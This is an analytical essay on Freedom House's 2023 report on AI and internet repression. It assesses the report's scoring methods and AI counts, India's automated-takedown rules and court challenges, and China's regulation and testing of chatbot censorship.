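# Freedom on the Net 2023: Freedom House's findings on artificial intelligence and repression

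## How the report scores countries and counts uses of AI

Freedom House, a US nonprofit founded in 1941, studies and campaigns for political rights and civil liberties. Its best-known publication, *Freedom in the World*, rates those rights country by country. Since 2011, after a pilot in 2009, it has also published *Freedom on the Net*, an annual assessment of how freely people can use the internet. *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, the 13th edition, came out on 4 October 2023. Three staff members, Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023), wrote the main essay, the thematic text that opens each edition. A separate report supports each country's score.

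The 2023 edition covers June 2022 to May 2023 in 70 countries, which are home to 88 percent of the world's internet users. More than 85 analysts and advisers worked on it. They found that conditions worsened in 29 countries, improved in 20 and showed no net change in 21. Freedom House reported a 13th consecutive year of global decline. China ranked last for the ninth year in a row, with 9 points out of 100. Iran's score fell the most, by five points, according to the press release *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), while the Philippines lost four points and Belarus, Costa Rica and Nicaragua lost three each.

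Freedom House compiled the edition's two headline figures about AI separately from the country scores, which reflect very little about AI. It counted 22 countries whose laws push platforms to remove speech automatically, and 16 where someone used generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video on request) to distort political information.

### From checklist to score

A country's internet freedom score is its total on 21 questions, where more points mean more freedom. Five questions cover obstacles to access, such as high prices, poor infrastructure and deliberate shutdowns, and are worth 25 points in total. Eight cover limits on content and are worth 35. The last eight cover violations of user rights, including arrests, surveillance, violence and hacking, and are worth 40. Each question is worth three to six points and has subquestions, nearly 100 in all, that list what a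 researcher should consider.

Freedom House recruits at least one outside researcher or organisation per country and trains them in its method to draft the country report. These authors then attend a regional review meeting, where participants criticise the draft scores and adjust them according to set coding guidelines. Freedom House staff edit and fact-check the reports, then review all the scores again to keep them comparable between countries. A country with a total score of 70 or more is rated Free, 40 to 69 Partly Free, and 39 or less Not Free. In its *Acknowledgements* (2023), Freedom House withholds the authors' names for 19 countries, including China and India, because those authors wished to remain anonymous. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents readers from judging those authors' expertise.

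The question about blocking carries six points. Its subquestions cover whether the state blocks journalism or political speech, whole platforms, or tools for getting around censorship. The last subquestion covers technology bought "to automate censorship or increase its scope". A government that already blocks some opposition websites might buy a machine-learning filter and block more pages. If the researcher then proposes lowering the score from three points to two and the regional meeting agrees, a country with a total of 40 falls to 39 and moves from Partly Free to Not Free. Readers can see the lost point but can't tell whether the filter or the longer list of blocked pages caused it, because subquestions aren't scored separately.

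AI or automation comes up under two other questions, on manipulation of online information (four points) and state surveillance (six). Together with blocking, these questions account for 16 of the 100 points, and most of what they cover has nothing to do with AI. Three of their 21 subquestions mention AI or automation, and only one, on surveillance, uses the words "artificial intelligence". The subquestion on manipulation mentions "automated systems" in the same phrase as individuals and companies that governments secretly employ to promote a particular view.

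The question about forcing platforms to delete posts doesn't mention automation, though one would expect the finding about the 22 countries to show up there. A law that makes platforms scan for banned speech can lower a country's score on that question, but it would do so because of the deletions, whether people or software carry them out.

The global decline therefore doesn't measure AI's effects, as Iran's case shows. After Jina Mahsa Amini died in custody in September 2022 and protests spread nationwide, the authorities repeatedly restricted internet connections and blocked WhatsApp and Instagram. They also executed two people for alleged blasphemy on Telegram and increased surveillance, in which AI may have played some part. But according to Funk and colleagues, the protests overwhelmed Iran's technically advanced censorship system, and the authorities cut off service because subtler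 tools had failed. The other large declines also seem to reflect actions that don't require machine learning. The Philippines blocked 27 websites and made people register SIM cards under their real names, officials in Costa Rica harassed journalists, and courts in Belarus and Nicaragua imposed long prison sentences for online speech.

The press release nonetheless stated that innovations in AI "contributed to" the decline, and Time (2023) repeated the claim, reporting a decline "partially as a result of AI". That could be true, but the scores can't establish it because they don't separate the effect of AI from other causes. The main essay has better support for its finding that the question on manipulation lost more points on average over ten years than any other question. Most of that decade came before generative AI was widely available, though, and people still did much of the manipulation.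 Progovernment commentators, who covertly promote a government's line online, were active in at least 47 countries during the period the 2023 edition covers.

### The two AI counts

For the main essay, Freedom House staff identified several ways AI had made repression worse and gathered information on them across all 70 countries. They used the country reports, their own research, and outside sources, including the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database (a public catalogue of harms involving AI) and Graphika (a firm that investigates online influence campaigns). Freedom House then released a spreadsheet with the data and sources for each country, so readers can check individual entries. However, Freedom House does not describe a regional review meeting for the AI counts like the one it uses to test the scores.

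A count is also much cruder than a score because it records only whether a country is on the list. One fabricated clip that hardly anyone watched counts as much as a year-long campaign.

"At least 16" means that staff found a documented case in 16 countries. They found none in the other 54, though cases there may have gone undetected. Funk and colleagues call the figure "likely an undercount" because fact-checkers have trouble telling whether content is AI-made and many companies do not have to label it. Fact-checkers could also mistake ordinary editing for AI, so the true number of countries with a documented case could be below 16.

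The count of "at least" 22 countries with laws on automated removal is uncertain mainly because the laws can be read in different ways. Governments generally publish their laws, so staff are less likely to miss one. Freedom House included laws that require automated systems outright and laws that do so indirectly, by setting removal deadlines so tight that platforms need machines to meet them. A stricter reading would give fewer countries. The press release refers to laws that "mandate" machine learning, while the key findings use "mandate or incentivize". That difference is important, and the looser wording is accurate. The key findings on the website also give 21 countries where the body of the essay gives 22, but this hardly matters.

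Neither count comes with a figure for an earlier year, so neither can show that the practice is growing.

### Checking the experts

All of this rests on expert judgement, which can be checked for some kinds of censorship. Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler (2023), in *Is remote measurement a better assessment of internet censorship than expert analysis?*, compared expert ratings with records based partly on technical measurement. From Freedom House they used the Key Internet Controls, yes/no answers published alongside the scores. They compared these with data from V-Dem, an academic project that surveys many experts per country, and from Access Now, a digital rights group that detects shutdowns through software and volunteers' reports and then confirms each one by hand. The comparison covers whether the government shut down the internet and whether it blocked social media in each of 325 country-years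 between 2016 and 2020.

Freedom House, Access Now and V-Dem all agreed on shutdowns in 64 percent of cases and on social media blocks in 58 percent. V-Dem accounts for much of the disagreement. The published figures imply that Freedom House and Access Now agreed with each other on shutdowns in about 85 percent of cases and on blocks in about 74 percent. When these two differed, Freedom House was usually the one reporting censorship. It recorded a shutdown that Access Now did not in 12 percent of cases, while the reverse happened in 3 percent. For social media blocks, the figures were 23 percent and 3 percent.

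When the sources disagree, Access Now is sometimes right. Freedom House alone recorded shutdowns in Zambia in 2016 and 2020, where the evidence leaves open whether the government acted or the network failed. It also recorded one in the Philippines in 2020, when the government had closed a major broadcaster and cut phone service, but there was no sign of an internet shutdown. In other cases the experts are right. For example, other sources confirm a 2019 social media block in Kazakhstan that is missing from Access Now's data. Access Now needs local people to confirm each event, and few can safely do so in very repressive countries. Of the 30 shutdowns that both sets of experts reported and Access Now did not, 20 were in North Africa, the Middle East or Central Asia. Some disagreements are only about definitions, such as whether Telegram counts as social media.

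Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler conclude that expert ratings are more likely to include censorship that did not happen and less likely to omit censorship that did. They have a stake in the question because both have worked for the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency that paid for the initial research and switched from Freedom House's data to Access Now's in 2020. But they publish their data and code, and their conclusion fits the individual cases they describe.

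Fletcher and Hayes-Birchler test only two yes/no questions, not the full 100-point score. Software can detect a blocked website or a dead connection from outside, but not a post that a platform deletes because a government wants it gone, so they exclude such removals. Their data don't cover the subject of the AI counts and can't be used to check the figures of 22 and 16 countries. If Freedom House's experts do lean towards finding repression, that is another reason to treat the words "at least" with some care.

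### Bias and donors

Other critics suspect political bias. *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* compares Freedom House's democracy ratings with rival indices and tests whether a country's ties to the United States explain the differences. It finds consistent evidence of a substantial bias in favour of US-friendly states before 1989, and weaker evidence of a smaller bias in later years. The Hudson Institute's *Freedom House Turns Partisan*, a critique from the right, examines reports on the United States, Britain, Israel, Denmark and Poland. It accuses Freedom House of treating disputed policy questions, such as immigration and abortion, as human rights issues and so marking down mainstream conservative parties.

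Neither work tests the internet scores, but the criticism has some bearing on them because the same organisation produces both sets of ratings by a similar process. Freedom House answers such charges in its *FAQ* for *Freedom in the World*. It says that staff vet analysts for political bias, that proposed score changes must rest on real events, and that other analysts and outside experts review the scores and compare them across countries. It responds to the charge of favouring Western values by saying that it derives its questions from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These safeguards should catch an individual author's bias, but they would do less about an outlook that authors, reviewers and staff all share, which is closer to what the critics allege.

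The US State Department, the Dutch foreign ministry, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, Amazon, Google, Verizon, the Internet Society, the Hurford Foundation, Lilly Endowment and the New York Community Trust funded the 2023 edition. Google and Amazon build AI systems and run platforms that the edition's recommendations would regulate. Freedom House states that donors do not influence its research priorities, findings or recommendations. The main essay is some evidence for this, since it criticises Google and Amazon's streaming service Twitch by name for laying off staff and argues that self-regulation is not enough. It also calls the Biden administration, whose State Department was helping to fund the work, "a global leader" for restricting spyware, though the praise may have been deserved. Testing whether funding affects the scores would require repeating the comparison with rival internet freedom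 indices and checking whether donor countries score higher than they should.

### The funding cut and the 2026 edition

That list understates how much Freedom House relied on US government money. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that it received $80 million in government grants in 2024, 88 percent of its revenue. In January 2025 President Trump froze foreign aid, and Freedom House lost more than 80 percent of its programmes and laid off a large part of its staff. On 4 March the State Department ended its grant for *Freedom on the Net*, which had covered half of the project's annual budget.

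Freedom House found other funding and still assessed 72 countries that year, but the work behind the scores seems to have become less extensive. The 2023 edition had an outside author or organisation for every country. *Acknowledgements* (2025) lists about 20 named experts and organisations, plus anonymous ones from four countries, and refers to "summaries of country-specific developments" instead of the earlier full reports. Staff probably did more of the drafting.

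The 2026 edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), is smaller again. It covers 38 countries, with coverage of 34 others paused. The note about the pause gives no reason but includes a request for donations, and lack of money is the obvious explanation.

| Edition | Countries assessed | Worse | Better | No net change | Share that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70 | 29 | 20 | 21 | 41.4% |
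| 2025 | 72 | 27 | 17 | 28 | 37.5% |
| 2026 | 38 | 16 | 8 | 14 | 42.1% |

The 2025 figures come from the PDF of Freedom House's *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* (2025). In the web version, Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) report 28 countries in decline, which would raise the share to 38.9 percent.

The 2026 figure can't support reading the last column as a dip followed by a new deterioration. Freedom House chose the 38 countries to cover a range of regions, regime types and kinds of internet control. This is a reasonable way to keep a smaller survey interesting, but the sample doesn't represent the other 34 countries. Scores might well change more in countries picked because their governments control the internet in notable ways. The share of all 72 countries that declined could be anywhere from 22 percent (16 countries), if every paused country held steady or improved, to 69 percent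 (50 countries), if every one got worse. The claim of a 16th consecutive year of global decline has the same weakness.

A fair comparison would recalculate the earlier years using only the same 38 countries. Following a single country across editions avoids the sampling problem, as long as Freedom House continued to cover it, but does not account for the change in who drafts the assessments.

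## India: laws that make platforms remove posts by machine

Freedom House counts 22 countries with automated removal laws. Some of these countries explicitly require platforms to use software, while others only set tight deadlines for removal. The key findings on the website give the number as 21, but the PDF gives 22 throughout, so 21 is probably an uncorrected error.

The essay describes three of these countries, India, Vietnam and Nigeria, but doesn't count countries with explicit duties separately from those with tight deadlines. Separate counts would be useful because a deadline is weaker evidence of automation. In all three countries, the deadline starts when officials notify a platform about content. If the notice identifies a particular post, an employee can delete it quickly. Platforms need software when they receive thousands of notices or must also find copies that nobody has reported.

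### India's 2021 rules and the BBC documentary

India scored 50 in 2023, which made it Partly Free. It is Freedom House's main example of a country that explicitly requires platforms to remove posts by machine. In February 2021 the government issued the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, or IT Rules. According to Freedom House, these require large platforms to use AI-based tools to moderate broadly defined types of content, such as speech that could undermine public order, morality or national security, and anything officials had previously ordered removed.

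Rule 4(4), the relevant clause, was much narrower. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, a summary by an Indian non-profit that explains legislation, lists two kinds of material that the clause covered: depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and information identical to something already blocked. Officials can demand removals on grounds of public order and morality, but the clause didn't require platforms to search for such speech themselves. Platforms also only had to "endeavour" to deploy the technology, so a company that made a reasonable attempt but missed most copies had arguably complied.

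Early in 2023, the authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict access in India to a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat when Narendra Modi, now prime minister, was the state's chief minister. Freedom House inferred that the IT Rules then required both platforms to scan for further posts sharing the film. Its blog post *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom’s Decline* (2023), published the day after the report, stated the scanning requirement as fact. Allie Funk, the essay's first author, went further in an interview with TIME. She said the platforms now had to remove "every single post that mentions that BBC documentary" without any new order, and called this "censorship in perpetuity".

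These versions differ a lot in practice. If a user downloads a blocked clip and uploads the same file again, software can match the file's digital fingerprint to a stored one. Rule 4(4) was about identical copies like this. If another user cuts the clip to 30 seconds and adds Bengali subtitles, the post still shares the film, so it falls within Freedom House's reading, but it isn't identical to what the government blocked. If someone else writes that the ban was a mistake and shows none of the film, YouTube would have to delete the post only under Funk's version. She may have been speaking loosely in the interview, but TIME's readers got the impression of a much broader law than India had. Matching identical files also needs little or no machine learning, so "AI-based" is an exaggeration.

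It is also doubtful that the order triggered the rule. Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes the two sections of the Information Technology Act that officials use. Section 69A lets the government order blocking on specified grounds. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but a platform can lose that protection by ignoring an official notice about unlawful content. Freedom House doesn't specify which power the authorities used against the film. A government adviser said at the time that the information ministry had used emergency blocking powers, which derive from Section 69A. Rule 4(4), however, refers to material removed under Rule 3(1)(d), which covers court orders and Section 79 notices. On a literal reading, then, the platforms had no duty to look for copies of the film.

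A cautious company might have scanned for further copies anyway, but Freedom House gives no example of YouTube or Twitter finding one that way. It documents a blocking order and a rule that encouraged automation. That is enough to include India in the count, which covers laws that only "incentivize" machine removal.

### Vietnam and Nigeria

Vietnam, which scored 22, is a clearer example of a government making platforms remove posts by machine. Regulations from August 2022 allow its Ministry of Public Security to block any platform that fails to remove "toxic" content within a day of notice. Officials have since explicitly told companies to use AI to remove such content. They have also reportedly made Meta remove all criticism of certain Communist Party officials, which a company can hardly do by hand because new posts appear constantly.

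Nigeria, which scored 60, looks like the weakest of the three cases, though it counts as much toward the total as Vietnam does. A code of practice from October 2022 gives companies 48 hours to remove content after a government agency notifies them. That is long enough for a person to read a post, take advice and decide whether to remove it, unless the notices come in large numbers. The code followed a seven-month block on Twitter, which President Muhammadu Buhari had imposed after the company removed a post in which he appeared to threaten separatists with violence. Freedom House says it is unclear how far the authorities have enforced the code since Bola Tinubu won the presidency in February 2023.

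### India's three-hour deadline

On 10 February 2026 India's IT ministry amended the IT Rules and gave platforms ten days to comply. According to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, the government cited the growing misuse of deepfakes and other synthetic media to mislead people, violate their privacy or threaten "national integrity". The October 2025 draft mainly covered labelling AI-made content, according to the law firm JSA (2026). The final version also shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints. *Meity Notifies The IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Khaitan & Co, lists the changes.

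| Duty | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove non-consensual nude or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve complaints about unlawful content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve other user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |
| Automated tools on large platforms | "endeavour to deploy" | "deploy" |

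The change in the last row brings the law much closer to what Freedom House wrote about it in 2023. The ministry confirmed in its published FAQ that it wanted a clearer and stronger duty. The duty now also covers synthetic content, according to Chambers' *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*. Khaitan & Co mentions no change to the requirement that copies be identical, so Funk's account still overstates the law.

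The three-hour deadline applies to any content that officials or courts declare unlawful, whether or not it was made with AI. In the 2026 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, Vesteinsson supports labelling but reports that civil society groups fear the government will use the deadline to silence independent journalism and satire. Platforms will tend to remove whatever a notice covers because three hours leaves little time to evaluate it.

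The government has a good case for making platforms remove fake nudes of real people quickly, because every hour the images circulate does harm. But those images have their own two-hour limit, and the harm they do is little reason to make platforms remove a satirical video about a minister within three hours.

An employee could still delete a single post within three hours, but would have trouble getting a lawyer's opinion on whether the notice was valid. Khaitan & Co advises companies to strengthen their staffing and tools, including automation and real-time monitoring, which suggests that the deadline pushes them towards software. The amended rules also clarify that a platform keeps its safe harbour when it removes content to comply with them, including by automated means. A company therefore risks much less by wrongly removing a post than by wrongly leaving one up, which could lose it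 that legal protection.

On 30 March 2026 the ministry published further draft amendments, which it described as "clarificatory and procedural". The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights organisations, disputed that description in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* and warned that the changes could expand censorship and weaken due process.

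Vesteinsson doesn't repeat the 22-country count or give a new one. A new count would not have been comparable, because the 2026 edition covers only 38 countries. India's law has clearly become stricter, but Freedom House's 2026 essay can't show whether more countries now have similar laws.

### The court cases

X Corp, which runs X (formerly Twitter), had challenged the notices themselves before the government shortened the deadline. In March 2025 the company asked the Karnataka High Court to rule that officials could not order removals under Section 79, according to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025). It argued that Section 69A and its 2009 rules already provide a removal procedure with better safeguards against arbitrary decisions. X also objected to the Sahyog portal, a Home Ministry system for sending removal notices to platforms. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case in September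 2025. LiveLaw reports that the court regarded the portal as a means of cooperation between government and platforms and rejected the charge of censorship.

X appealed, and others brought similar cases. In February 2026 the comedian Kunal Kamra and Haresh Jagtiani challenged the portal and the rule behind it in the Bombay High Court, according to The Wire's *Supreme Court Stays HC Proceedings Challenging Legality of Sahyog Portal*. Kamra argued that officials were using the portal to avoid the safeguards of Section 69A and to block posts without telling the people who wrote them. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court put X's appeal on hold while it considered the government's request that it take over four such cases, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*. The stay did not stop officials from sending notices.

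Users won on one point that autumn, when a High Court held that natural justice requires notifying the affected user, although the rules don't, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026).

Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, describes a legal challenge to automated blocking. On 25 November 2026, Manu Jain, social media head of the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, petitioned the Delhi High Court against Meta and two ministries. Jain wants the court to strike down a central part of the automated blocking mandate and alleges that Meta's systems now suppress lawful political expression.

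Sinha blames the mandate for a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms. That may be right, but more notices from officials could also produce a surge, even if employees handled every one. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, had already reported in August that Meta and X were restricting more posts by journalists, parties and activists, and traced this to officials' Section 79 notices. Separating the two causes would require figures from Meta on how many posts officials named and how many its software found by matching.

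In a case about unauthorised recordings of court hearings, Meta's lawyers told the Delhi High Court (2026) that proactively identifying the offending posts on Facebook and Instagram was not technically feasible. This could be consistent with Jain's complaint, since matching a file already on a list is much easier than recognising any recording of a courtroom. But given the AI models available in 2026, the obstacle seems more likely to be cost than technical feasibility.

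### Who gets the blame

Freedom House argues that automated removal hides the government's role in censorship. When software deletes a post, the user sees a platform enforcing its rules and may never learn that officials wanted the post removed. This could ease what some researchers call the digital dictator's dilemma, in which leaders want to control online speech but fear that the controls will anger the public.

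India offers mixed support for this. In November 2026 Congress's youth wing protested at Meta's offices in three cities. Billboards in Karnataka showed Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the uniform of the Hindu nationalist organisation from which Modi's party, the BJP, grew. Some of the anger was clearly directed at Meta. But the billboards also called Meta the BJP's son, and Jain is suing the government too, so the protesters easily saw political involvement in the removals. A well-organised national party can work this out more easily than an ordinary user who has had one post removed.

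Software also contributes less to the secrecy than Freedom House suggests. If nobody has to tell users about a government order, they don't learn of it even when a person removes the post.

Freedom House accepts that platforms need automated moderation. Software can detect covert influence campaigns and spare human moderators from viewing child abuse imagery and graphic violence. It also makes mistakes, especially with slang and languages other than English, which is a serious problem in a country as multilingual as India. Rule 4(4) covers both child abuse imagery and previously blocked political material, and the same matching software can search for both, so banning the software would do a lot of harm. It makes more sense to control who can add material to the list of banned content and to give people a way to get material removed from the list.

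### The proposed remedies

Freedom House recommends that governments require independent audits of AI systems, a human alternative to automated decisions, clear notice to users, and a means of appeal and redress. It says companies should not let software remove content without the opportunity for meaningful human review. In its view, courts should decide what is illegal, and platforms should keep safe harbour, or legal protection from liability, for most of what users post. Freedom House also urges companies to fight excessive government demands in court, as X has done in India.

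Its model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024. Under the act, a platform that removes a post must give the user reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. The user can complain, and the platform can't rely on software alone to decide the complaint. When an authority orders a removal, the platform must tell the user about the order. The largest platforms must also pay for independent audits every year and give approved researchers access to data. Under these rules, many Indian users would have learned why their posts disappeared, but officials could still have banned the same content, because the act leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws.

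India has adopted parts of this. Rule 4(4) has required human oversight and periodic review of automated tools since 2021, at least on paper. In October 2025 the government announced that only senior officers could issue removal notices, which must state the legal basis and the exact location of the content, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). A high-ranking official reviews the notices every month. But that official works for the government that issued them, and because platforms have three hours to comply, the review usually comes after the deadline for removing the content. The High Court's ruling on notice to users is closer to what Freedom House had in mind.

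The United States has also prioritized fast removal, but for a much narrower category of content. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal provisions took effect in May 2026, platforms have 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. Vesteinsson welcomes the law's aim but says civil society groups are concerned that it lacks safeguards against false reports.

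## China: rules on what chatbots may say

China, which ranked last in the 2023 edition, was among the first countries to write rules for controlling what chatbots say. India's removal rules deal with posts already published, but a chatbot writes a new answer to each question. A government that wants to control those answers has to influence what the model learns, how its developer tunes it, or what the service lets through to the user.

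Freedom House reports that in February 2023, Chinese regulators ordered Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, to block access to ChatGPT on their services, including through third-party apps. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese app store. Chinese developers had to uphold "core socialist values" and accept controls on their training data. Their chatbots refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed pro-democracy protests in 1989, and repeated the Communist Party's claims about Taiwan.

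Some of this happened after the coverage period ended in May 2023, though the essay doesn't say so. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), a law firm's briefing on the new rules, reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT apps on 31 July. This is presumably the Apple removal, though the briefing doesn't name the store. The store told developers that their apps lacked a licence to operate in China, so the formal reason for the removal was licensing, not the apps' output.

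### Chatbots as a way past censorship

Freedom House calls generative AI a possible "double-edged sword" for authoritarian governments. OpenAI and Google trained ChatGPT and Bard on text from the global internet, including material that some states suppress. A student could ask either chatbot about events covered on a blocked news site. But a chatbot trained on censored sources could spread that censorship further. Freedom House expects governments to bring chatbots under control much as they did social media.

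The hopeful half of this argument holds only if people can reach a foreign chatbot and its answers are better than what they can already read. China began blocking access to ChatGPT in February 2023. Researchers have since tested whether foreign chatbots' answers are better.

### From the draft to the final rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on 11 April 2023 (Cai and Zhu, 2023, *Comparative analysis of the ‘Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence*). The final text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023), is usually called the Interim Measures in English. The CAC adopted it on 23 May and issued it with six other agencies on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

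Article 4 requires providers to uphold core socialist values and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. An accurate account of a massacre could easily count as harming the nation's image. Under Article 17, services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

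The final version is softer in several places:

- It covers only services offered to the public in mainland China. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, notes that it leaves out research and internal use.
- The draft required a security assessment of every generative AI product before public release. Article 17 limits this to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, though a general chatbot almost certainly counts.
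- The draft made providers guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final text asks for effective measures to improve these qualities.
- The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a prohibited answer. The final text still requires correction but drops the deadline.

Freedom House wrote that developers must "ensure" the truth and accuracy of training data, which is closer to the draft than to the final rules. The CAC dropped a demand that companies couldn't have met, since nobody could guarantee the truth of billions of web pages, but it kept the political duties in Article 4.

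The essay also wrongly states that the CAC approved 41 suppliers of generative AI services in June 2023. The official list contained 41 algorithms, according to Zhang's *China Unveils First List of 41 Registered Deep Synthesis Algorithms* (2023). Companies had registered them under separate rules, in force since January, on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and other machine-made media. One company can register several algorithms, and registration isn't the same as approval of a chatbot. The list included Baidu's PLATO, a large language model, but also the delivery company Meituan's customer service software. *China's cyberspace authorities release list of domestic registered deep synthesis service providers* (2023), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, called the entries "41 providers", and Freedom House may have picked up the mistake from coverage like this.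 Digital Policy Alert's *Published Second CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* links the authorisation of public chatbots to a later list, from 1 September.

### How a company tests its chatbot

The Interim Measures don't explain how to measure whether a chatbot upholds core socialist values. In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, supplied a method in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. A company must assess its own service, or hire someone to do it, and submit the report when it files with the regulator. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report.

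The assessment starts with the training data. A company samples each source before collecting from it and must reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collection, then filters all the data with keywords, software classifiers and human spot checks. Finally, people inspect at least 4,000 items from the whole dataset, and 96 percent must be free of such content. The document also prohibits training on information that China blocks. If companies obey, a Chinese chatbot can't offer the indirect access to foreign news that Freedom House hoped for.

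TC260 defines 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and nine concern discrimination. The rest are mostly commercial and personal harms, such as stealing trade secrets or invading privacy. Much of the list would therefore look ordinary in Europe. A company should keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight violations of socialist values, and update it every week. It should also have at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks.

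To test refusals, the company draws at least 300 questions from each of two further banks, which hold at least 500 questions each. The chatbot should refuse the questions in the first bank and answer those in the second, which include some about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

Suppose a company's new chatbot fails a test, and the company adds keywords such as "1989" and "protest" to its filter. The results below are invented, but the sample sizes and pass marks come from TC260.

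| Test | Sample | Pass mark | First version | With more keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 900 | 930 | 950 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 (95%) | 276 | 291 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 (5%) | 9 | 21 |

The first version fails because it answers too many forbidden questions. The new keywords fix that, but they also block harmless questions about the fall of the Berlin Wall or the protests of 1919, so the second version fails because it refuses 7 percent of the questions it should answer. The company must either use a filter that recognises what a question is about or teach the model an approved answer, which counts as clean even if it leaves out the most important facts.

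The limit on wrongful refusals makes crude censorship harder, since a chatbot that avoids Chinese politics altogether would fail. But the limit applies only to questions in the second bank. The company writes both banks, so it can put a question about Tiananmen in the first and one about the founding of the People's Republic in the second.

A national standard followed, and the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) has been in force since 1 November 2025. It keeps the 5 percent limit on bad data, the 90 percent pass mark for answers and the sizes of the keyword library and question banks. According to a summary by the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, the refusal thresholds are also the same as in 2024. The section on training data no longer explicitly bans blocked information, though the filtering rules would still remove much of it. DeepSeek, Alibaba,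 Baidu and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the standard. The US research centre CSET, which translated it, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

There is some evidence that regulators enforce these rules. The CAC reported that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. After a campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Because the regulator is describing its own success, these reports are better evidence of its goals than of actual changes.

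### Putting the same questions to Chinese and American models

The most useful comparison is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), which tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu asked the questions mostly in both Chinese and English, and generally repeated each one in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Most of the models date from 2023, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o represent 2025.

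In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent. Pan and Xu counted short replies as refusals if they contained phrases such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". Some of these replies may therefore reflect a lack of information, but that could hardly explain a gap this large.

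They also measured how often an answer missed the key facts entirely. DeepSeek's answers did so about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models and about 8 percent for the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This is arguably worse than a refusal, because a reader who has never heard of Liu has no reason to look further.

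These results could arise because the training data lacks the facts, because the developer tuned the model to avoid a subject, or because a filter on the service intercepts the question or answer. Pan and Xu tried to isolate the effect of training data by comparing languages. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All of them did refuse more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or general caution can't explain most of that gap.

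This points towards tuning and filters, especially for refusals. A model that has never read about Liu Xiaobo is likely to guess. Models apologise and decline to answer because someone trained them to, or because a filter replaced their answer. But the language comparison isn't a perfect test, because the Chinese standards also require companies to filter English training data, so missing facts could affect answers in both languages.

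The timing is also loosely consistent with regulation having an effect. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. But Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain this, and that their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes a study in *Nature* that found Chinese state media in a public dataset used to train language models. The researchers took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on little or no such material, and trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. Its answers were then more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. After 64,000 examples, its answers described China as democratic, while the original model's had called it an autocracy.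 Because the researchers changed the training data themselves, the experiment shows cause and effect, which Pan and Xu's comparison can't.

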